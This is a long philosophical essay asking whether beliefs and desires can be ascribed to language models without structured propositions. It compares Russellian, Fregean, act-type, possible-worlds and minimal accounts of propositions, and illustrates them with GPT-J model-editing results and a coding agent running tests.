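# Must propositions be structured to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models?

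## What a report of belief or desire says about a language model

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting, hoping or fearing, which people report by saying what someone believes, wants, hopes or fears. "Galileo believes that the earth moves" reports one. Philosophers have disputed for more than a century what has to be so for such a report to be true, mostly with human beings in mind. The dispute now extends to language models, the computer systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because people describe these systems in the same vocabulary. Take two everyday examples:

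- The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- The model wants the tests to pass.

Someone who has used a chatbot to plan a trip to France might make the belief report. A programmer might make the desire report after watching a coding system repeatedly rewrite a file until the program passes its automatic checks. Whether either report can be literally true depends both on what goes on in the system and on what the report claims.

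### Subject, attitude, proposition

On the usual analysis, such a report has three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S picks out the subject, A the type of attitude, and P is a sentence expressing a proposition. In the belief report, the subject is the model, the attitude is believing, and the proposition is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A proposition here is what someone believes, wants or says, and what two people share when they believe the same thing. It is not a sentence of any particular language, so Galileo could say "La terra si muove" and express the same belief as an English speaker who says "the earth moves".

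Attitude and proposition vary independently. A system might believe that the tests pass, want them to pass, or both. The difference matters to the programmer because a system that believes the tests pass has reason to stop work, while one that wants them to pass but does not yet believe they do has reason to continue. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is true if the world already is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the subject wants it.

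The desire report fits the form less neatly, since "wants the tests to pass" has no "that" clause. It is natural to paraphrase it as "wants that the tests pass". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, such paraphrases are controversial, and they look strained for sentences like "Jack fears Jill". The paraphrase seems fairly harmless here, because "the tests pass" is already a complete sentence that can be true or false.

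Why suppose that a report relates its subject to some further thing, a proposition? The best-known support comes from an inference that everyone makes without effort:

- Galileo believes that the earth moves.
- Sara believes that the earth moves.
- So there is something they both believe.

In logical notation, with B for believing, g for Galileo, s for Sara and p for what they believe, the premises are Bgp and Bsp, and the conclusion is ∃x(Bgx & Bsx), meaning that there is something they both believe. The inference is valid if "that the earth moves" names one thing and believing is a relation to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* treats this relational reading as the received view. Similarly, if Sara believes everything Galileo says, and he says that the earth moves, then she believes that the earth moves. The same pattern applies to a tourist and a language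 model. If both believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, there is something they both believe, however little their internal workings have in common.

The inference requires something that two people can share, but leaves open what sort of thing that is. Crawford (2014) describes in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?* how the philosopher Michael Jubien proposed to do without propositions by relating a believer to several items, such as the property of being a dog and the property of barking. Crawford objects that someone who believes that all dogs bark and someone who believes that all barkers are dogs are related by belief to the same items, so a premise that mentions only the items cannot establish that two people believe the same thing. His own replacement for propositions is a type of act, predicating one thing of another in a particular way, though he concedes that a defender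 of propositions may call these act types propositions.

The common phrase "object of an attitude" is also misleading, because it suggests that a believer's thoughts are directed at a proposition, when they seldom are. *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes* (Buchanan and Grzankowski 2019) distinguishes what a belief is about from its content, which is how it represents things as being. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about a tower and a city, and its content is a proposition. Someone can likewise fear that the earth moves without being afraid of any proposition.

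An attitude also requires more than just any relation to a proposition. Buchanan and Grzankowski imagine a woman standing two feet from a notebook that contains a French sentence about pugs. She bears some relation to the proposition that the sentence expresses, but nobody would call it belief. They argue that she can bear this relation without representing pugs as being any way at all. The same goes for a server that merely stores the text of a guidebook. The question is what more a language model would need to have an attitude.

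### The system under description

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then appends a likely one and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Training has two stages, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's prediction of the next token on an enormous body of text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good responses and on human rankings of its outputs, so that it follows instructions rather than just continuing text. The weights usually stay fixed when people use the finished model, but the activations,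 which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a given text, change with every token.

Millière and Buckner argue only that a language model's training objective cannot by itself settle whether the model has beliefs. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. Anyone who draws this inference overlooks the model's further training and mistakes the objective that shaped the model for a full account of what it does.

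Developers usually build an agent that edits files and runs tests by connecting a language model to tools, databases and some form of memory, and by feeding the results of each step back to the model as new text. In a report of desire, "the model" could therefore mean the trained network or the whole agent, and the two may want different things, if they want anything. A goal that comes from one task's instructions and lasts only as long as the task is more plausibly a state of the agent than a permanent feature of the network.

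A report of belief or desire can also be ambiguous about time. Philosophers distinguish lasting attitudes (standing or dispositional) from currently active ones (occurrent). In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and has the belief in mind, and standing the rest of the time. Most human beliefs are standing ones at any given moment. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's activations encode its active attitudes and its weights encode its lasting ones. A network that is processing no text could then still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, much as a sleeping person does. The division is rough for agents, which may also keep information in files outside the network,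 but it helps prevent mistaking an active desire for a lasting one. If a coding agent is now trying to make a test pass, that is evidence of an active desire, but much weaker evidence that the underlying network has a lasting one.

### Sentence, proposition, vehicle, behaviour

Much of the argument about language models depends on structure, but the word "structure" can apply to four different things, which are easy to confuse because the same English sentence describes them all.

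The reporting sentence has structure. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" consists of ordered words that recur in other sentences. The proposition may or may not have structure. Some philosophers take it to have parts, perhaps the tower, the city and the relation of being located in. Others identify it with the set of possible worlds (total ways things might have been) in which the tower is in Paris, and that set has no part for the tower or the city. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, which would be a brain state in a person and a pattern of activations or an arrangement of weights in a language model. It has structure in the relevant sense if it contains reusable parts that the system combines by rules. Behaviour can also be structured. A system that handles "Jerry loves Paul" but not "Paul loves Jerry" behaves less systematically than one that handles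 both, and an observer can establish this without examining the inside of either system.

An experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers describes, shows that a language model's output can fit a belief on one prompt but not on a related one. The researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it supplied "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place after another to see where this brought the answer back. Apart from the last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers altered that layer to favour "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not yield "The Eiffel Tower".

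The localisation concerns the vehicle, or part of one. The travel advice and the failed reverse prompt concern the pattern of behaviour, which was orderly in one direction but not in the other. None of these results bears on whether the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has parts. They are all compatible both with the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds and with the view that they are built from objects and relations.

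Philosophers have reasons for inferring one kind of structure from another. Sentences express propositions, and since sentences have parts that combine systematically, it is natural to think that propositions do too. Jerry Fodor, the chief architect of the hypothesis that people think in an inner language, went further and argued that because the content of a belief is a proposition, the inner representation that carries it must have the syntax of a sentence. Each of these inferences needs its own defence. Grzankowski, writing alone, holds that a picture can have propositional content just as a sentence can, and that the two differ only in the vehicle that carries the content. If he is right, the content of a state does not determine its format.

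### The argument from structure

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to state the case against ascribing beliefs and desires to language models on grounds of structure:

1. Believing and wanting are relations to propositions.
2. Propositions are structured, or themselves represent the world.
3. A system can stand in those relations only if it has internal states of matching structure.
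4. Nobody has shown that language models have such states.
5. So nobody is yet in a position to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models.

The argument concludes only that no one has justified the claim that language models have beliefs, not that the claim is false. Even this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, that one may ascribe an attitude only after showing that its necessary conditions hold. People have ascribed beliefs to one another for millennia while knowing almost nothing about brains, so a defender of the argument has to explain why the standard should be stricter for models.

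Premise 2 also has a complication, because its two halves place different requirements on a believer. If propositions have parts, it at least makes sense to require matching parts in the believer. If propositions represent but have no parts, an internal structure has nothing to match, and it follows at most that the believer must represent things as the proposition does. The argument as a whole therefore depends on the claim about structure.

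Each premise has opponents. Jubien rejects premise 1, but his account still leaves room for doubt about language models. It credits the believer with an ability to "hook together the constituents in the right way", and a sceptic can question whether a language model has that ability as easily as whether it has structured states.

Defenders of the minimal account reject premise 2. On this account, propositions are only abstractions from possible mental states that are exactly alike in what they represent. *Propositions On The Cheap* presents it as a simpler alternative to both the classical theory and its recent revisions. Buchanan and Grzankowski, who defend such an account, hold that propositions need not represent anything or have structure, even if the mental states with those contents do. Those who identify propositions with sets of possible worlds also deny that propositions need structure.

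Interpretationists, dispositionalists and some representationalists oppose premise 3. Interpretationists hold that a system has an attitude if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. Dispositionalists hold that having an attitude is being disposed to act and react in fitting ways. Neither view requires a particular internal format. Representationalists do require an internal representation that plays the role of a belief or a desire. Fodor insisted that these representations are sentences, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others deny this or leave the question open. Chalmers likewise holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought.

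That leaves premise 4, an empirical claim that can go out of date. Millière and Buckner survey experiments in which language models, on specific tasks, track which attribute belongs to which entity by adding a distinctive vector to the activations for both. This looks like some kind of structure, but according to Millière and Buckner, it is still debated whether it is the classical, sentence-like kind. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on how closely the structure must match the classical kind under premise 3.

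Some doubts about whether language models have beliefs and desires don't depend on this argument. One is that a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, which counts against stable beliefs. Another, which Millière and Buckner credit to Patrick Butlin, is that desire in a fuller sense requires an agent to learn a coherent, integrated set of goals, whereas most artificial agents get their goals from designers.

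Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether it has beliefs and desires. None of the five steps mentions experience, and a system might satisfy every condition for belief on some theory without having any experience. John Searle has argued, however, that mental states must be at least potentially conscious, and anyone who agrees with him will want to know about consciousness before granting beliefs to a machine. This objection rests on a general view of the mind and would apply equally whether or not propositions had parts. Chalmers regards consciousness as the harder problem, because the gap between computational facts and experience is much wider than the gap between computational facts and attitudes.

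## Structured propositions, sets of possible worlds, and what each asks of a believer

Premise 3 of the argument from structure requires a believer's internal states to match the structure of what it believes. How much structure they must match depends on what a proposition is. The main theories of propositions differ on what a person or a language model would have to be like to believe, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

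### Objects, properties and relations

In 1903 Bertrand Russell proposed that propositions contain the things they are about. Gottlob Frege objected that Mont Blanc "with all its snowfields" was not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high. Russell replied that the mountain itself was part of what people assert when they say how high it is.

Modern Russellians usually write propositions as ordered tuples, which are lists whose order matters. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) uses for the work of Nathan Salmon and the early work of Scott Soames, the Eiffel Tower sentence expresses

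⟨⟨e, p⟩, IN⟩

where e is the tower itself, p is Paris, and IN is the relation of being in. The tuple is true if and only if e stands in that relation to p. Its order distinguishes it from ⟨⟨p, e⟩, IN⟩, the false proposition that Paris is in the Eiffel Tower, which has exactly the same constituents. Longer propositions contain shorter ones. The proposition that the tower is not in Paris, for example, is ⟨NEG, ⟨⟨e, p⟩, IN⟩⟩, where NEG is the function that swaps truth and falsity.

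One constituent of this tuple is the Eiffel Tower itself, so a believer cannot match the tuple by containing its parts. The believer must instead represent the tower itself as being in Paris. This requirement concerns what the believer's state is about, and it can be hard to meet. A system that only shuffled the letters of the tower's name, with nothing to connect them to the tower, would fail it. But the tuple leaves the format of the state open, and does not require an internal stand-in for each constituent, arranged in a matching order. Believers may have such stand-ins, but that is a claim about how representation works, and it needs its own evidence.

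The tuple is also a poor guide to format because its own form is partly arbitrary. ⟨IN, ⟨e, p⟩⟩ would do the same job as ⟨⟨e, p⟩, IN⟩, and nothing seems to make one rather than the other the real proposition. David Kaplan, who revived Russell's idea in the 1970s to explain how words like "I" and "that" refer, called structured propositions a picture and not a theory. In his formal work he instead used functions from possible worlds and times to truth values. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, notes that it is often unclear whether the standard theories are accounts of what propositions are. If the brackets are only notation, we have no reason to look for them in a brain or a network.

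### Senses

"Hesperus" is an old name for Venus when it appears in the evening, and "Phosphorus" is an old name for Venus when it appears in the morning. Suppose Sara knows both names but doesn't know that they name the same planet. She accepts "Hesperus is bright" and rejects "Phosphorus is bright". For a Russellian, both sentences express the proposition ⟨⟨v⟩, BRIGHT⟩, where v is Venus, so Sara seems to both accept and reject that proposition.

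The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on attitude reports explains how Frege's puzzle arises. By a principle that Saul Kripke named disquotation, anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Sara accepts both "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is not bright", so on the Russellian account she believes a proposition and its negation, although she has made no mistake in logic. If we add the converse principle, that someone who rejects a sentence does not believe what it expresses, we contradict ourselves in describing her, because we must say that she both believes and does not believe that Venus is bright. Salmon accepts that Sara believes the same thing under either name and has defended this view at book length, but many philosophers find it incredible.

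A language model would pose the same puzzle if it answered questions about a singer correctly when they used her stage name and wrongly when they used her legal name. Whether the model believes that she was born in Leeds would then depend partly on grain, which is how finely a theory distinguishes contents.

Frege's own solution was that a name has a sense, a way of presenting the thing it names, and that propositions consist of these senses rather than the things themselves. The Eiffel Tower sentence expresses a combination of the sense of "the Eiffel Tower" and the sense of "is in Paris". The predicate's sense is incomplete, or "unsaturated", and the name's sense completes it. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express different propositions because the names present Venus differently, so Sara can believe one without believing the other.

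Frege requires more of a believer than Russell does, because the believer must both represent the tower as being in Paris and think of the tower in the right way. Sara's two ways of thinking of Venus must also differ somewhere in her, or she would treat the two names alike. But that difference could take many forms, such as two separate mental symbols or one large network of associations that responds differently to different cues.

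Frege's theory is difficult to apply to language models for a reason that also affects people, who attach different senses to the same name. A painter who works on the tower, a child who has seen it on a postcard and a model that has met it only in text probably don't think of it the same way. The mismatch is clearest with "I". If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", he does not mean that Alice thinks of him in the first person. If a report were true only when the speaker's sense matched the believer's exactly, few reports would be true even of people. Fregeans can reply that a suitably related sense is enough, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the main task is then to specify what counts as suitably related. A strict standard would still rule out most of the beliefs people ascribe to each other, while a loose one might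 allow ascribing beliefs about the tower to the model, depending on how the model represents it. Under either standard, the answer doesn't depend on whether that representation has parts.

### The unity problem

Anyone who builds propositions from parts has to explain why the result is true or false. Russell saw the difficulty in the sentence "A differs from B". Analysis yields A, difference and B, but listing these three does not restore the claim that A differs from B. Likewise, someone who lists the Eiffel Tower, Paris and the relation of being in has not claimed anything. Making the list a tuple does not obviously help, since the tuple ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ is neither true nor false. A theorist can stipulate that ⟨⟨e, p⟩, IN⟩ is true if and only if the tower is in Paris, but then the tuple gets its truth conditions from the stipulation and needs an interpreter, just as a sentence does.

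*Redundancy of the act* separates the question of what unites the elements of a proposition from the question of why the resulting structure can be true. Some kind of metaphysical glue could explain the unity without explaining why the structure can be true.

Russell seems to have thought that the relation in a proposition holds the other parts together by actually relating them. This seems to fit the true proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but not the false proposition that it is in Rome. If the second proposition consisted of the tower's being in Rome, it would not exist, and a tourist who thought the tower was there would have nothing to believe. Edward Zalta, a more recent theorist, accepts a version of Russell's view but holds that the tower fills the gap in "is in Rome" whether or not it is there, so the proposition exists even though it is false. Whether it is true or false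 is then a brute fact. Critics object that this confuses a proposition with what would make it true.

Jeffrey King, Soames and Peter Hanks find it mysterious that an abstract object should represent anything independently of all minds and languages, so they explain the truth conditions of propositions by what thinkers and speakers do. King identifies the proposition that the tower is in Paris with a fact about language, roughly that some language has words for the tower, the city and the relation of being in, joined by a syntax that its speakers interpret as ascribing that relation to the tower and the city. If speakers had interpreted the same syntax as denying the relation, the same sentence would have been true only if the tower was not in Paris.

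Other philosophers reject this shift to thinkers. Trenton Merricks holds that propositions have no parts, that they represent the world essentially, and that nothing explains why they do. Speaks (2011), in *Propositions are properties of everything or nothing*, identifies the proposition that Amelia talks with the property of being such that Amelia talks. If she talks, everything has this property, including rocks, and if she does not, nothing has it. The proposition is true if and only if something has the property, and the property does not represent anything. The unity problem therefore gives a reason to look at what thinkers do, but it does not show that propositions are made of thinkers' acts, or even that they represent.

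### Propositions as types of acts

In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, Soames now identifies a proposition with a type of mental event. Whenever someone thinks of the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, they predicate being in Paris of the tower. The proposition is the type to which all such events belong, actual or possible. It represents the tower as being in Paris only because anyone who performs an act of that type does so, and it is true if and only if the tower is as that person represents it. Nothing else is needed to unite the tower and the property of being in Paris, because the thinker brings them together in a single act.

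Attitudes are defined in terms of this act. To entertain the proposition is to predicate being in Paris of the tower. To judge it is to also endorse that predication, and to believe it is to judge it or be disposed to judge it. So someone who has never considered whether the tower is in Paris can still believe that it is, if they would judge it true at once.

Soames thinks that predication is usually automatic and unconscious. In one of his examples, someone who sees the duck-rabbit drawing switch from one animal to the other predicates one property of the lines and then another. On his view, predication also does not require the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. He calls agents cognitively primitive if they cannot think "That's not true" about a thought they have just had, because they have no way to refer to it. He allows that such agents can still believe that something is not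 green, by forming the property of not being green and predicating it directly.

Hanks gives predication a stronger meaning, on which whoever predicates a property of an object is thereby committed to the object's having it. A review of his book *Propositional Content* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reproduces his notation for the proposition that Clinton is eloquent, ├⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩. Each part stands for a type of act. "Clinton" stands for referring to Clinton, "ELOQUENT" for expressing eloquence, and the turnstile for predicating. The proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would be ├⟨the Eiffel Tower, IN PARIS⟩. Asking a question or giving an order combines the same elements in another way, which Hanks marks with "?" or "!" in place of the turnstile.

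But people often utter a sentence without committing to it. An actor may say on stage that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and someone may say "If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the guidebook is wrong". Hanks responds that both speakers do predicate being in Rome of the tower, but in a context that cancels the usual commitment. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is not obvious that this response succeeds. If a stage needs a mark for cancellation, an ordinary conversation may also need a mark for assertion. The proposition by itself would then be neutral, which Hanks denies.

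This disagreement affects how to describe a chatbot that writes a story in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. If the chatbot can predicate at all, it predicates without endorsement on Soames's theory, and in a cancelling context on Hanks's. The story doesn't show, on either theory, that the chatbot believes the tower is in Rome. Soames can explain desire more easily, because he can treat wanting the tests to pass as another attitude built on the neutral act of entertaining that they pass. Hanks holds that assertions, questions and orders have no common content, so he has to explain what a programmer first wants and then believes once the tests pass.

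Propositions can be distinguished more finely if they are treated as types of acts rather than as tuples. "Logicism" names the proposition that arithmetic is reducible to logic. According to Soames, someone can believe that Russell defended logicism without being able to explain what logicism is, but nobody can believe that Russell defended the proposition that arithmetic is reducible to logic without entertaining that proposition. Both beliefs ascribe the same relation to the same man and proposition, and they differ only in what the believer has to do. Hanks applies the same idea to Frege's puzzle in *Structured propositions as types* (2011), where he treats the contents of names as types of acts of referring. He can distinguish these types finely enough to give two names for one planet different contents.

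### Can a language model predicate?

Act theories thus require a believer to be able to predicate, whereas tuple theories do not. Soames treats predication as primitive, so he gives no definition against which to test a model. His examples suggest that a system must represent a particular object, have a property available, and represent the object as having that property. To predicate a relation, it must also represent which object fills which role. A system that linked the tower, the city and the relation of being in, but did not represent which was in which, would not have predicated anything.

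In the experiments mentioned earlier, language models linked attributes to entities. Such a link is more than a record of which words tend to occur together, but it does not by itself show that the model has a particular thought. The same link between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" could underlie the thought that the tower is in Paris, the thought that its parts came from Paris, or no thought at all. Better evidence would show that the model responds differently when the roles are swapped or the sentence is negated, and that it uses the link in other tasks.

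The travel advice that GPT-J produced after researchers altered it to favour Rome provides a little evidence of this last sort. That advice would be surprising if the alteration had only changed which word follows "The Eiffel Tower is in", but expected if the model now represented the tower as being in Rome. The model's failure on the reverse prompt, "Rome has a tower called", is weaker evidence against this than it might seem, because Rome has other towers and saying where the Eiffel Tower is differs from saying something about Rome.

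It is harder to show that a model endorses what it predicates. Much of what it writes is fiction, quotation or an answer that someone asked it to give, so a single output can't settle the question. The evidence would have to come from how the model uses the claim in tasks where its truth matters. It is therefore reasonable to think that some models can predicate simple properties, at least on some tasks, but whether and when they judge remains open.

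Predication does not seem to require a structured vehicle, because one event can be an act of several types. When a ship flies the signal flag for the letter H to announce that it has a pilot on board, hoisting the flag both picks out the ship and ascribes a property to it. Neither the white half of the flag nor the red half stands for the ship or the pilot. Hanks's theory comes closest to implying that a structured vehicle is required, because his proposition consists of several acts, but each act need not have its own internal event or symbol.

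Soames's account of perception supports the same conclusion. He holds that seeing a poster as red is one way of predicating redness of it. But he also describes the content of vision as holistic, meaning that it may be impossible to change one element without drastically changing the rest. His account doesn't require the visual state to have one detachable part for the poster and another for its colour.

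### Sets of possible worlds

In the late 1950s and 1960s, logicians who studied possibility and necessity began to assign truth values to sentences relative to possible worlds. This made it natural to identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, a model with only two yes-or-no facts, whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and whether the tests pass, has four possible worlds.

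| World | Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? | Do the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | Yes |
| w₂ | Yes | No |
| w₃ | No | Yes |
| w₄ | No | No |

The proposition that the tower is in Paris is the set {w₁, w₂}, and the proposition that the tests pass is {w₁, w₃}. Logical operations become operations on sets. The proposition that the tower is in Paris and the tests pass is the overlap of the two sets, {w₁}. The proposition that at least one of these is true is {w₁, w₂, w₃}, and the proposition that the tower is not in Paris is {w₃, w₄}. A set of four worlds has sixteen subsets, so this model contains sixteen propositions, including the full set, which is true in every world, and the empty set, which is true in none.

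Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of this approach, represents a believer's state by another set, B, of all the worlds compatible with what the believer takes to be true. The believer believes a proposition P if and only if P is true in every world in B (B ⊆ P). A coding agent whose state is {w₁, w₂} believes that the tower is in Paris and has no view about the tests. If it then runs the tests and learns that they pass, only w₁ remains in B.

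The unity problem does not arise in its original form, since {w₁, w₂} has no part that stands for the tower or for the relation of being in. Soames still objects that a set of worlds, like a list, does not represent anything by itself. Whether or not he is right, having the belief depends on which worlds the believer's state leaves open. Stalnaker explains that in terms of how the believer is disposed to act. A page of sentences, a map and a trained network might all leave open the same worlds.

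### The case for finer distinctions

Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds does not help with Frege's puzzle. Kripke argued that an ordinary name refers to the same individual in every possible world where that individual exists. If so, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true in exactly the same worlds, and on this view they express the same proposition. Sara therefore cannot believe that Hesperus is bright while doubting that Phosphorus is.

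Necessary truths make the problem worse. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition, the set of all worlds. So do "1 + 1 = 2", "There is no greatest natural number", and every other truth of mathematics. Anyone who believes one of them would therefore believe them all.

A believer would also believe every consequence of its beliefs. If Q is true in every world where P is true, then P ⊆ Q. If B ⊆ P as well, then B ⊆ Q, so whoever believes P also believes Q. Philosophers call this closure under logical consequence, and use "logical omniscience" for the idea that a thinker knows every logical truth. If a believer has contradictory beliefs, no world is compatible with all of them, so B is the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the believer would believe everything.

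A coding agent shows how odd this is. Whether a program passes a fixed test generally follows from its code, the test and the rules of the programming language, if the computer works properly. On this view, an agent that believed all these things would already believe the result. Yet programmers and coding agents run tests because they do not know whether the program will pass.

Structured propositions avoid these results. "Bachelors are unmarried" expresses a proposition that contains the property of being a bachelor, while the proposition expressed by "Brothers are male siblings" does not. Treating propositions as tuples doesn't imply that a person who believes one also believes the other, or believes everything that follows from either. Some defenders of sets of worlds try to get the same benefit by adding impossible worlds, such as worlds in which a thing both has and lacks a property.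 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many think Soames showed in the 1980s that this approach leads to serious difficulties when combined with other plausible assumptions.

The case against sets of worlds supports finer-grained propositions, but a theory can be fine-grained without giving propositions structure. George Bealer distinguishes propositions that are true in all the same worlds by how logical operations generate them, but he denies that they have parts. Merricks and others hold that propositions are simple. A structured theory can also be coarse-grained, as the Russellian tuple for Venus shows. So anyone who argues for structured propositions from Sara's predicament, or from ignorance of mathematics, needs a further reason to prefer them to fine-grained propositions without structure. The usual reason is that structure naturally explains why sentences with different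 parts express different propositions. This is a good reason, but it concerns sentences and propositions, and we can infer little from it about brains or networks.

Max Cresswell offers a compromise. He thinks the word "that" is ambiguous, so a clause like "that Max runs" sometimes names a set of worlds and sometimes a finer structure, here the pair of Max and a function that maps individuals to the worlds in which they run. The sets are still what is true or false, and only some attitude reports are sensitive to the finer structures. If Cresswell is right, a report that a model believes something may be true when the clause names a set of worlds and false when it names a structure.

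### Stalnaker's replies

Stalnaker denies that people's ignorance of logic and mathematics refutes his view. Part of his defence, which Schwarz adopts in *Logical omniscience*, is that nobody directly observes a failure to give a necessary truth full credence, since "credence" is a theoretical term for a degree of confidence. We observe people saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", complaining to a cashier about change they have miscounted, or making a stupid move at chess. A theory has to explain these remarks and actions, and it might do so without finer propositions. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't provide such an explanation.

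Stalnaker suggests that students who doubt a theorem lack information about which proposition the sentence expresses. This information is contingent, since the words might have meant something else, so a set of worlds can represent its absence. The suggestion works well for a student faced with unfamiliar notation, but less well for one who knows what each symbol means and how the symbols combine. The sentence's truth follows from these rules of meaning together with mathematical truths that hold in every world, so by closure the student should already know that it is true.

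Stalnaker's other explanation is that a person's beliefs may be fragmented into separate compartments, each with its own set of worlds and each guiding action in different circumstances. Each compartment is still closed under consequence, but a conclusion that needs one premise from each of two compartments may appear in neither. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes how Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea, with a crossword puzzle as an example. A solver looks at a row of blanks followed by "MT" and cannot think of an English word that fits. Asked whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt", the same person immediately says yes. The solver has the information for answering the question but not for filling in the blanks. Elga and Rayo record this in a table that lists the information the person can use in each choice situation.

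The altered GPT-J fits such a table fairly well, because the information that the tower is in Rome was available for travel advice but not for the reverse prompt. On the possible-worlds view, we need not suppose that the two prompts called for different propositions.

Compartments explain failures to retrieve or combine information, but they are less convincing where all the relevant information is already in use. Chess players have the rules and the position in mind throughout a game, yet miss winning moves that follow from them. Zeynep Soysal objects that diagnosing every such case as fragmentation is ad hoc. Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang make the difficulty precise. Suppose that a student can see that formula s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, and can answer questions about both entailments in the same situation. On Elga and Rayo's theory, the student's degrees of confidence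 in that situation must obey the laws of probability and respect both entailments. The student is therefore never more confident of s₁ than of s₂, or of s₂ than of s₃, and so never more confident of s₁ than of s₃. The theory then predicts that the student can also detect that s₁ entails s₃, but real students can miss this kind of connection. Putting the two entailments into separate compartments would not explain the failure, because the student can answer questions about both in one situation.

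*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* suggests that such failures often come from the way a mind processes its representations, and it reinterprets one of Stalnaker's own examples to show this. A machine receives two whole numbers, and a separate component registers whether each is odd or even. Together the components' states determine whether the sum is odd or even, since two even numbers or two odd numbers have an even sum. But the machine cannot use this information until an engineer adds a third component that compares the outputs of the other two. Stalnaker takes the example to support fragmentation. On the paper's reading, the original machine lacks a mechanism for computing the answer, and its beliefs, if it had any, would not be divided. The paper describes another possible machine, which compares formulas in pairs and detects that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but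 fails to detect that s₁ entails s₃.

As the article acknowledges, this alternative does not yet fully solve the problem of logical omniscience, but it seems to account better for the chess player and for the agent that has to run its tests. Stalnaker's compartments explain the crossword solver, and his point about language explains unfamiliar notation, but neither fully explains someone who has everything needed for a conclusion in view and fails to draw it. Defenders of structured propositions can describe this person more easily, because for them the premises and the conclusion are different things to believe. But they too must turn to the person's processing to explain why he or she drew one conclusion and missed another.

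### From proposition to believer

Even if explaining what a thinker infers requires looking at its internal processing, it does not follow that the state carrying a belief must have the same parts as the proposition believed, as premise 3 requires. The machine that receives two numbers needs the right connections between its components, but not a component for each constituent of the proposition that the sum is even.

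The signal flag shows more directly that a proposition can have structure that its vehicle lacks. A Russellian can identify what the flag conveys with a tuple of the ship and the property of having a pilot on board, but no part of the flag corresponds to either element. If propositions are sets of worlds, an English sentence has structure that its proposition lacks, because its words have no counterparts in the set it expresses.

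A defender of premise 3 can object that a flag means something only because sailors, who already have thoughts, agreed on a code, and that the thoughts that give signals their meaning may need to have parts themselves. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of how thought works, such as the language of thought hypothesis, and such a theory needs support from the way thinkers reason and combine ideas. The structure of propositions cannot provide that support by itself. Even if Russell, Frege or Soames is right about what people and models would both believe when they believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it doesn't follow that a model needs a state with one part for the tower and another for the city.

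## The minimal account, which starts from attitudes and abstracts propositions from them

The theories in the last section start from what propositions are and then ask what a believer must be like to stand in the right relation to one. In *Propositions On The Cheap*, Buchanan and Grzankowski instead start from beliefs, desires and other states that represent the world, and arrive at propositions by ignoring every difference between states that represent exactly the same thing. Their account is attitude-first because it explains propositions in terms of what attitudes represent.

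### Inheritance and mental causes

The account opposes a classical view on which propositions are abstract objects that represent the world by their very nature. The view also includes the inheritance thesis, that mental states represent as they do because of the propositions to which they relate a thinker. Suppose Carla believes that there is beer in the fridge. On the classical view, the proposition that there is beer in the fridge represents the fridge as containing beer whether or not anyone ever thinks about it, and Carla's belief does so because she grasps that proposition. Philosophers often attribute the view to Frege and Russell, but according to *Propositions On The Cheap* it is highly doubtful that Russell ever held it, and not certain that Frege did.

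The argument against inheritance starts from the fact that attitudes have effects. Carla walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes that there is one in the fridge. If the desire and the belief help to cause the walk, they are presumably physical states of Carla. According to the inheritance thesis, her belief represents the fridge because an abstract object does. But it is mysterious how an abstract object could give a physical state any of its properties, let alone the property of representing something.

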